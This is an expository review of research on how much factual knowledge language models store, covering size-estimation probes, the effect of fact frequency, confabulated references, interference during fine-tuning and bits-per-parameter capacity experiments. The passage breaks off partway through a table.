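### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) extended closed-book testing to 201 models, the smallest with 135 million parameters. The aim was to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. If each parameter can hold only a few bits of factual information, a model that stores more facts needs more parameters. The questions therefore cover facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular university opened.

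The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mainly for the easy tiers, because most of its questions were easy whatever difficulty Li requested. Another 557 came from Wikidata and 345 from records of computer science researchers. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier versions of the test.

Six "landmark" models determine the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the least capable landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that none of the six can answer.

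| Tier | Landmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | What is the capital of Norway? (Oslo) |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? (Edward Elgar) |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? (1938) |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? (1980) |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine founded? (1810) |
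| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? (2006) |
| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill located? (Canada) |

About 15 percent of candidate questions did not fit this scheme, because a weaker landmark got them right and a stronger one got them wrong. Li dropped these as probably ambiguous. A later check for people and places that share a name removed another 89 questions, leaving 1,311.

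Another language model grades the answers. For full credit on a question about a researcher, a model must give the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Giving only the field earns half credit. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the seven tiers.

### How closely the score follows size

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can count them. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 such models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

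$$\text{score} \approx 24.2 + 15.9 \, \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{N}{1 \text{ billion}}\right)$$

A model with 1 billion parameters should score about 24 percent, one with 10 billion about 40 percent, one with 100 billion about 56 percent and one with 1 trillion about 72 percent. In the fit, the logarithm of size accounts for 91 percent of the variance in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$).

The line is straight partly because of how Li built the test. Scores on any single tier follow an S-shaped curve. They rise fastest on the fourth tier, by 29.7 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. They rise by only 7.2 points on the first tier, because most models already answer its questions correctly, and by 2.2 on the seventh. Averaging seven such curves, spaced along the size scale, gives a nearly straight line. A different mix of questions would change the line's slope and might bend it. The fit is not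 circular, because only five of the 93 models helped to define the tiers, and the others still fall near the line.

A harder problem is that the models differ in more than size, so 15.9 points is the return on a tenfold increase in parameters plus whatever else came with it, such as more training text. Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. Google's Gemma 3 models score as follows:

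| Gemma 3 parameters | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 270 million | 14.3 |
| 1 billion | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | 33.0 |
| 12 billion | 40.0 |
| 27 billion | 46.5 |

This is about 16 points per tenfold increase, almost the same slope as for all 93 models. But even here, Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model on much more text than the 1-billion-parameter one. The T5 experiments are therefore still better evidence about the effect of size alone, although they cover a far narrower range.

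Fine-tuning can also move a model far from the line. Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, scores 45.6 percent, less than Meta's own 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scores 52.2 percent. Li left out of the fit some models that fine-tuning had degraded or that refused unusually often. On a wider set of 100 open models, $R^2$ is 0.815, so the figure of 0.910 describes models mostly free of these problems.

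### Total and active parameters

Of the 93 models, 41 are mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers are divided into alternative blocks called experts. Li found that total parameter count predicts these models' scores better than active parameter count does ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41).

One of the Qwen 3.5 models has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. It scores 64.7 percent, close to the line's prediction for a model with 397 billion parameters (about 65 percent) and well above its prediction for one with 17 billion (about 44 percent). The natural explanation is that different experts hold different facts, so a test with many questions draws on all of the parameters even though answering one question uses few of them.

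The difference between the two $R^2$ values probably overstates the advantage of total over active parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-analysed the first version of Li's study and noted that most of the active counts lie between about 10 and 40 billion. With so little variation, active counts cannot explain much of the variance in scores, even if they matter. Sturb and LawrenceC preferred to compare the errors in the size estimates, which were typically a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones. Total parameters still predict better by this measure, but the margin is modest.

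### Newer models of the same size

Developers have improved their training data and methods a great deal since 2023, so a new model might be expected to know more than an old one of the same size. Li tested this by adding a release date to the fit:

$$\text{score} = a + b \log_{10} N + c\,t,$$

where $t$ is the release date in months. If newer methods packed more facts into each parameter, $c$ would be positive. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, $c$ was +0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.13 percentage points a month. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to +0.33 points, so the result is not distinguishable from zero.

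Li compared this with the "densing law", a claimed trend in which the capability of models per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. That trend would have raised scores by 1.29 points a month, which the data clearly rule out. Scores at a fixed size did rise quickly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by about 2 points a month. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they rose by only 0.03 points a month, though that figure is based on just 10 models.

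A likely reason is that a reasoning method helps with far more questions than an obscure fact does, such as the founding year of a town in Maine. Better data and training can therefore make a small model reason like an older, larger one without giving it the larger model's store of obscure facts.

The result does not rule out some improvement. A gain of 0.13 points a month adds up to about 4 points over the whole period, as much as nearly doubling a model's size would add. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to a roughly fivefold increase in size. By comparison, a doubling every 3.5 months would have produced a more than 600-fold increase.

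Refusals could also be hiding progress, since some newer models refuse more often and each refusal scores zero. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the first version of the study deducted points for wrong answers, which favours models that refuse, and it found no improvement over time either. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated that analysis with controls for developer and model family, and again without the open-weight landmarks, and the trend stayed close to zero each time.

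### Estimating the size of closed models

Running the fit backwards turns a score into an estimated size:

$$N \approx 10^{(\text{score} - 24.2)/15.9} \text{ billion}.$$

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.5, but its score of 82.6 percent gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When Li held out each of the 93 open models in turn and estimated its size from the rest, 28 percent of the estimates were off by more than a factor of two and 14 percent by more than a factor of three. Estimates for the largest closed models are even less reliable, because few open models have more than 1 trillion parameters.

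The estimates also depend on how the test is scored. The first version of the study estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Models lost a point for each wrong answer, so small models that guessed freely could score below zero on the hard tiers. Li's code raised those negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so a high score corresponded to a larger model. Sturb and LawrenceC removed this adjustment, along with 131 questions that they judged ambiguous or wrong, and estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters.

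They presented 1.5 trillion as a sign of how unstable the method was, not as the true size. Li conceded in reply that "no single point estimate is honest". The current version of the study drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges.

Without the penalty, however, a model loses nothing by guessing, and guesses seem to account for much of the score on the seventh tier. SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, gets 18 percent on that tier, and GPT-5.5 gets 20 percent.

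The test treats a refusal as not knowing the answer, which lowers the scores of cautious models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6 percent overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 51.1 percent. On the fifth tier, the older model refuses 15 percent of the questions and the newer one refuses 85 percent. Under the formula, the gap in their overall scores would imply a more than twentyfold difference in size, which is implausible. Li therefore treats the size estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

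When two models from different developers both got an obscure question wrong, they almost never gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56 percent of the time when both were wrong, and Li infers that they have the same underlying weights. If so, many invented answers, like correct ones, are stable products of a particular set of parameters rather than random.

The choice of landmarks also affects the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 94 percent on the sixth tier, largely because its own correct answers determined which questions went there, so Li excludes it from the size estimates. Four of the other five landmarks are Qwen models, so the boundaries between the lower tiers partly reflect what one developer's training text covered. The hard tiers are also narrow in subject, and 43 percent of the questions in the top three are about computer science researchers.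 Li defined obscurity by which models failed, without counting how often each fact occurs in training text, so one cannot conclude from the tiers alone that rarity makes a question hard.

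## How often a fact appears in the training text

To find out whether rarity makes a fact hard to learn, researchers have to count how often it appears in the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for several open models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They ran software that tags every mention of a person, place or thing, which took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text. They then treated a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the one in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", relevant documents mention both Dante and Florence.

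The count is rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33 percent of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something useful.

Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, this model was more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) later found a similar pattern in snapshots of OLMo.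 The chance of a correct answer rose roughly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, and this was already true early in pre-training.

### Is rarity the cause?

Questions about rare facts might be harder for reasons other than rarity, so Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered the same kind of question with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions are not harder in themselves.

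The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions, which removed about 30 percent of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few. This is good evidence of a causal link, but the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, and a slightly weaker model would lose most on the questions it had a chance of answering.

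Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a way to run such experiments with less compute. They start from a snapshot taken partway through pre-training, edit the relevant documents in the next batch of text, and repeat only that stretch of training. Their results support the link between learning a fact and seeing its two entities together. But the documents that mention both entities did not fully explain which facts the model learned, so counts like Kandpal and colleagues' leave out part of the cause.

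Invented facts allow a cleaner test, because the researcher decides how often each one appears. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, wrote biographies of 20,000 invented people and mixed them into web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. They assigned names, birthplaces and employers independently of frequency, so the rare facts were no harder than the common ones. A model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned a fact that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. These thresholds may not apply to larger models. The test had the model complete a sentence from its training text, so it measured whether the fact was encoded. Answering an ordinary question about the fact could take more exposures.

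Lu and Zhang mainly wanted to test a cheaper way of training, which does most of its arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. On the mixed text, a model trained this way needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to learn the same facts, although its average loss on other web text was only about 2 percent higher. Rare facts account for few of the tokens in that average, so a developer who watches only the loss can miss a model's failure to learn them.

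### Popular and obscure entities

Many developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses monthly Wikipedia page views as a substitute. It introduces PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata about entities ranging from famous to obscure, and tests ten models on it.

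GPT-3, the best of the ten, answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, it scored 19 percent, compared with 16 percent for a model with 20 billion parameters and 15 percent for one with 6 billion. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests their country. Increasing model size mostly improved knowledge of popular entities.

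Kandpal and colleagues viewed model size more favourably, because BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with its parameter count. The two results are compatible. Kandpal and colleagues' rare questions had fewer than 100 relevant documents, but they came from Natural Questions, which mostly asks about well-known entities. A larger model needs fewer mentions to learn a fact, so it can learn rarer facts, as Li also notes. Facts about PopQA's most obscure entities probably appeared too rarely for any of the models tested to learn them.

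Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend line and estimated that a model would need over a quintillion parameters ($10^{18}$) to match people on the rare questions, although the figure in the paper's introduction is a quadrillion, a thousand times fewer. Both figures suggest that size alone was an impractical remedy, though neither is a useful forecast. Collecting more text looked no better, because the researchers compared five training collections and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each. Combining the collections would therefore add little about the rare facts.

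An entity's popularity still matters for newer models, though not equally for all of them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by how many statements Wikidata has about them. GPT-5.4 produced 24 percent of the expected facts about the least popular group and 39 percent about the most popular. The share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76 to 79 percent, so with obscure entities it mainly left out more facts. Llama 4 Scout produced less than 10 percent of the expected facts in every group.

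Models can also get facts about popular entities wrong. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered only 48 percent of general questions about the most popular entities. A famous person's birthplace can be little known, and page views measure interest in the person, not how often the training text mentions the birthplace.

Mallen and colleagues used popularity to decide when a model should look something up. They first gave GPT-3 a Wikipedia paragraph, chosen by a search system called Contriever, with every question. The table shows the percentage of all PopQA questions that GPT-3 answered correctly with and without the paragraph.

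| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24 | 10 |
| Wrong without it | 17 | 49 |

Retrieval corrected 17 percent of the answers and changed 10 percent from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer in only 14 percent of the cases where retrieval introduced an error, so most of these errors came from irrelevant text. Always retrieving gives 41 percent accuracy, never retrieving gives 34 percent, and a perfect rule for choosing when to retrieve would give 51 percent.

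Their rule, Adaptive Retrieval, sets a popularity threshold for each type of question, such as birthplaces or film directors. The system retrieves a paragraph for entities below the threshold and otherwise relies on the model's parameters. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on a separate set of questions. The best version scored 46.5 percent, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. On popular entities, this version had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering, so its score is not strictly comparable with the 51 percent. The rule also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because retrieval worked better than their own knowledge on almost every question.

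The rule relies on search working well for obscure entities, which it often does not. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that neural search systems also have trouble with rare entities, so retrieval alone does not make up for the model's weak knowledge of them.

### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "Energy" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 references. The main fit uses 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token and range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

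An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the published record. Matching details raise the score and contradicted ones lower it. A reference with the right title, authors and venue but the wrong year, and no identifier, scores 0.60. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The two scores are multiplied to give the reference's quality, from 0 to 1.

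The fitted formula is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 1,200,000 works, roughly the figure for climate change, the sum in brackets is $1.34 + 2.80 - 5.19 = -1.05$, which gives a quality of about 0.26. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

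| Parameters | 1,200,000 works (climate change) | 32 works (rural school dropout prevention) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

A model with 405 billion parameters is therefore only a little better on the rare topic than one with 8 billion is on the common topic. By the formula, a model needs ten times as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works.

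DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, was not part of the main fit. It scored 0.90 on climate change, close to the formula's 0.91, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention, where the formula gives 0.56. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding explains only a small part of the difference. Both figures are very uncertain. Changing the coefficient 1.48 by its standard error of 0.09, with the others held fixed, can lower the 33 trillion estimate to 18 trillion or raise it to 65 trillion.

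Because the curve is S-shaped, adding parameters helps most in the middle. Ten times the parameters would raise a score of 0.32 to 0.68, but a score of 0.02 only to 0.08 and a score of 0.90 only to 0.98. The references also look different in each part of the curve.

Template-filling is easy to see in the lowest-scoring models. SourceVerify confirmed only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of the nine works the model listed for political science were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* under different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

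On the steep part of the curve, models often name a real paper but get some of its details wrong. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30 percent of the references from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63 percent from one with 70 billion and 72 percent from one with 405 billion. The gains shrink near the top of the curve, where Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.76 and 0.81 across all topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.85, so the other three models' scores may not be the limit.

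### How far to trust the formula

The formula explains about 60 percent of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the variation remains unexplained. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 across the topics and Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05, although they are the same size. Differences in training data are a likely reason, but the formula has no term for them.

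$S$ is also an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training text because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, it mixes the frequency of facts with the number of facts available. A model asked about climate change can list the ten works it recalls most reliably out of more than a million, whereas for rural school dropout prevention there may be only a few dozen. Some of the effect of $S$ could therefore come from the larger number of correct answers available.

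A paper's citation count is a rough guide to how often it appears in the training text. If repetition matters, a small model should know mainly the most-cited papers, and a larger one should also know some less-cited ones. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that the references Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 similarly reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word once the papers had more than about 1,000 citations.

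The study is correlational. Smith and colleagues could not see the models' training text or change how often a topic appeared in it. They tested only scholarly references in English, which have a fixed format and may be unusually common in training text. Their prompt also asked for ten references and no commentary, so a model that had stored only three could not easily indicate that. The coefficients should not be applied to birthplaces or medical facts without a new test.

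Smith is also a co-founder of SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four researchers evaluated the service, and human reviewers agreed with it in 94.4 percent of 301 ratings. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so it did not inflate the scores by accepting fakes. But if it misses real papers more often on obscure topics, those errors account for part of the apparent effect of frequency.

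### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by how a network might store more facts than it can keep separate. The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features, or properties of the input, using two numbers. When the features usually occurred together, the networks represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the networks represented more than two by letting them overlap. This overlap, called superposition, causes interference, in which one feature looks like a faint trace of others.

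Applied to facts, the account treats each fact $i$ as a direction $v_i$ in a space with $N$ dimensions. At most $N$ directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more facts than that must let some of them overlap. Retrieving fact $i$ then gives

$$r_i = \langle v_i, v_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets measure how far two directions overlap. The first term is the signal from the fact itself and the sum is interference from all the others. For random directions, a typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The model recalls the fact if its signal is stronger than the interference. Repetition in the training text strengthens the signal, and a larger model has more dimensions and so less interference.

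The formula follows from this with a few more assumptions. In ordinary text, a few concepts are very common and most are rare, with frequency falling as a power of rank. If signal strength is also a power of frequency, and the number of dimensions is a power of model size, then the share of facts above the threshold is proportional to $P^a S^b$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. Its logarithm is a weighted sum of $\log P$ and $\log S$, as in the fitted formula. The theory does not require $\sigma$, which Smith and colleagues chose because it keeps quality between 0 and 1. Another explanation could also fit the same data.

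Measurements of real models support the geometry. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the directions for different tokens fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where the width $m$ is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Parameter counts grow roughly as $m^{2.5}$, so a model with ten times the parameters is about 2.5 times as wide, and its typical overlap (the square root of that average) is smaller by a factor of about 1.6. But these directions represent tokens, and a fact may involve many tokens and layers.

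### Forgetting through interference

If facts overlap, learning a new one should damage similar facts more than unrelated ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They first fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the new ones. When the fine-tuning included only facts it could already recall, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

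To test whether new facts push out old ones because the model's memory is full, the researchers taught it the countries of invented places. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on the old facts dropped by 39 points after a million new facts with blended names, but by no more than 4 points at any scale with random identifiers. A simple storage limit cannot explain this difference.

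The researchers also made names between these extremes by replacing parts of a blended name with random characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on old facts (points) |
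|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Blend with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Blend with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Blend of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two places. The chance of forgetting an old fact is then approximately

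$$g\!\left(\frac{\text{margin}}{\eta \sqrt{M \overline{\rho^2} / d}}\right),$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $M$ is the number of new facts, $\overline{\rho^2}$ is their average squared overlap with the old one, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The margin is the old answer's lead over its closest rival. Repetition in the training text plausibly widens this lead, which would help to explain why common facts survive, but the experiments varied overlap and not frequency. They also concern fine-tuning, so it remains an inference that interference causes the forgetting between exposures that Chang and colleagues observed in pre-training.

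Most of the damage can be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's existing output probabilities, which reduced the drop from about 15 points to about 2. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

A model may also retain much of what it learned about a fact after it stops producing that fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model facts one after another by repeating statements of them, then examined the facts it could no longer give in answer to any test question. The original statements of these facts had kept about 69 percent of the increase in log probability from training. When the model failed, about 69 percent of its answers gave the most recently learned fact instead. These results fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often encode rare facts that they fail to recall.

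## Training experiments that measure how many facts a model can store

Researchers who write the training text themselves can change the model's size or how often each fact is repeated while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible with web text. However, most of these experiments use small models and artificial facts.

### Counting bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program chose each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, then wrote the biographies from a pool of about 50 sentence templates per attribute. A typical biography begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

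When facts are drawn at random, the amount of information they contain is easy to calculate. A choice among $n$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 n$ bits, so a coin toss carries 1 bit and an employer picked at random from a list of 263 carries about 8.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
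| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also name the city where each person works, but this adds no information because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Learning which names occur in the text adds a few bits per person, or about 4 if the text uses 10 million of the 160 million possible names.

The number of bits a model has learned follows from its loss:

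$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0/e^{p_1}) + N \log_2 (S_0/e^{p_2})}{P}$$

$R$ is the capacity ratio in bits per parameter, $N$ is the number of people, and $P$ is the number of parameters. $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. $p_1$ is the average loss on a name, and $p_2$ is the average total loss on a person's attributes. A model that predicts every attribute correctly and with certainty has $p_2 = 0$ and gets credit for all 47.6 bits. A model with partial knowledge gets partial credit. For example, if it has narrowed an employer down to 16 equally likely companies, it gets credit for about 4 of the 8 bits.

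Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times, usually in new wording. The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Whether a network was deep or wide made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Compressing the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts version with 32 experts used just 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model with the same total parameters stored only 1.3 times as much. This controlled result supports Li's finding that total parameters predict factual scores better than active ones.

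*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) later applied the test to models that run text through the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that looping did not raise the capacity, so extra computation does not seem to replace parameters as storage. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeated the test at five levels of numerical precision and describes low-precision training runs in which the stored knowledge collapsed.

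### Why random strings give a higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The training text contained no facts. It consisted of strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. Since the strings have no patterns, a model can predict them only by memorising them.

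The researchers calculated how much of a string the model had memorised by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode it with the model's help, $-\log_2 p(\text{string})$, from 704 bits. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. One model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across all the models, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only about 9%.

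Morris and colleagues' figure counts everything a network can hold, in any form, while Allen-Zhu and Li's counts only names and attributes, which the model must connect to the right person across many wordings. The second figure excludes whatever the weights store about grammar and sentence templates. Training length also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so each string in a set of 36,000 would have been repeated more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. Neither study shows which difference matters most. The 2-bit figure is more relevant for estimating how many facts a model could use in answers.

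Neither number holds in every experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *Local Redundancy* (2026) found 1.7 for a model trained on synthetic time series and 1.0 for one trained on synthetic images.

Both main figures also measure what particular models stored, and better-trained models might store more. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) criticises Morris and colleagues, among others, for trying too few training settings and for training too briefly to fill their models when the datasets were large. If that is right, the straight-line relation between model size and capacity is less certain.

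### A capacity calculation, and why real models fall short

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits. That is enough for the records of 336 million people if each record takes 47.6 bits, excluding the name. The table shows how this number falls under less favourable training, assuming that Allen-Zhu and Li's ratios hold at this size.

| Training | Bits per parameter | People |
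|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 336 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 168 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times, with seven-eighths of the text junk | 0.05 | 8.4 million |

The last row comes from an experiment in which seven-eighths of the training tokens described a separate group of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The model could learn almost nothing about them, but including them cut its capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and none of this junk data.

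When the filler instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did no harm, so the damage seems to come from one-off facts rather than the volume of filler. Putting a special marker before every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that starting each Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org" could have a similar effect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also reports abrupt thresholds in both model size and the share of the text that carries the facts.

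Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these sources total 20.5 billion words, but they did not measure how much knowledge the words contain. The claim holds only if the words average less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each. Even if that is right, the estimate is for a model trained on every fact about 1,000 times, and few facts appear that often in web text.

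Real facts also seem to need more parameters than the biographies suggest. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on a table of 10 million real companies, with facts such as a company's legal representative or founding date. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce 95 percent of them exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to model size when the number of passes through the data was fixed, and a line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. These counts exclude the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

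The same relation held for facts from Wikidata. Lu and colleagues estimated that storing all 15 billion of them would take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. At that rate of one fact for every 67 parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model in the example would store about 120 million facts. The same model would store about 840 million facts (five for each of 168 million people) based on the biography figures for 100 exposures.

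Some of this gap probably comes from the stricter scoring, and some from the facts themselves, since a Wikidata answer can be one of millions of names. Training may also have been too short. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* points out that capacity in Lu and colleagues' results levels off only after about 1,000 passes, so their trillion-parameter estimate may be too high for a fully trained model.

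Lu and colleagues also found that models store related facts inefficiently. Learning who represents each company and which company each person represents took as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same was true of two companies' longitudes and the difference between them, even though subtraction gives the difference. The models saved capacity only when two attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type. Other abilities also use capacity. A model trained to classify product reviews as well as learn the company facts memorised fewer of the facts.

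### Memorised in one wording and unusable in answers

A model's ability to use a fact it has stored can depend on how the training text was worded. In an earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 people, always with the attributes in the same order. After 540 passes, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly.

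Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried many fine-tuning settings, and none solved the problem.

Varying the training text did solve it:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
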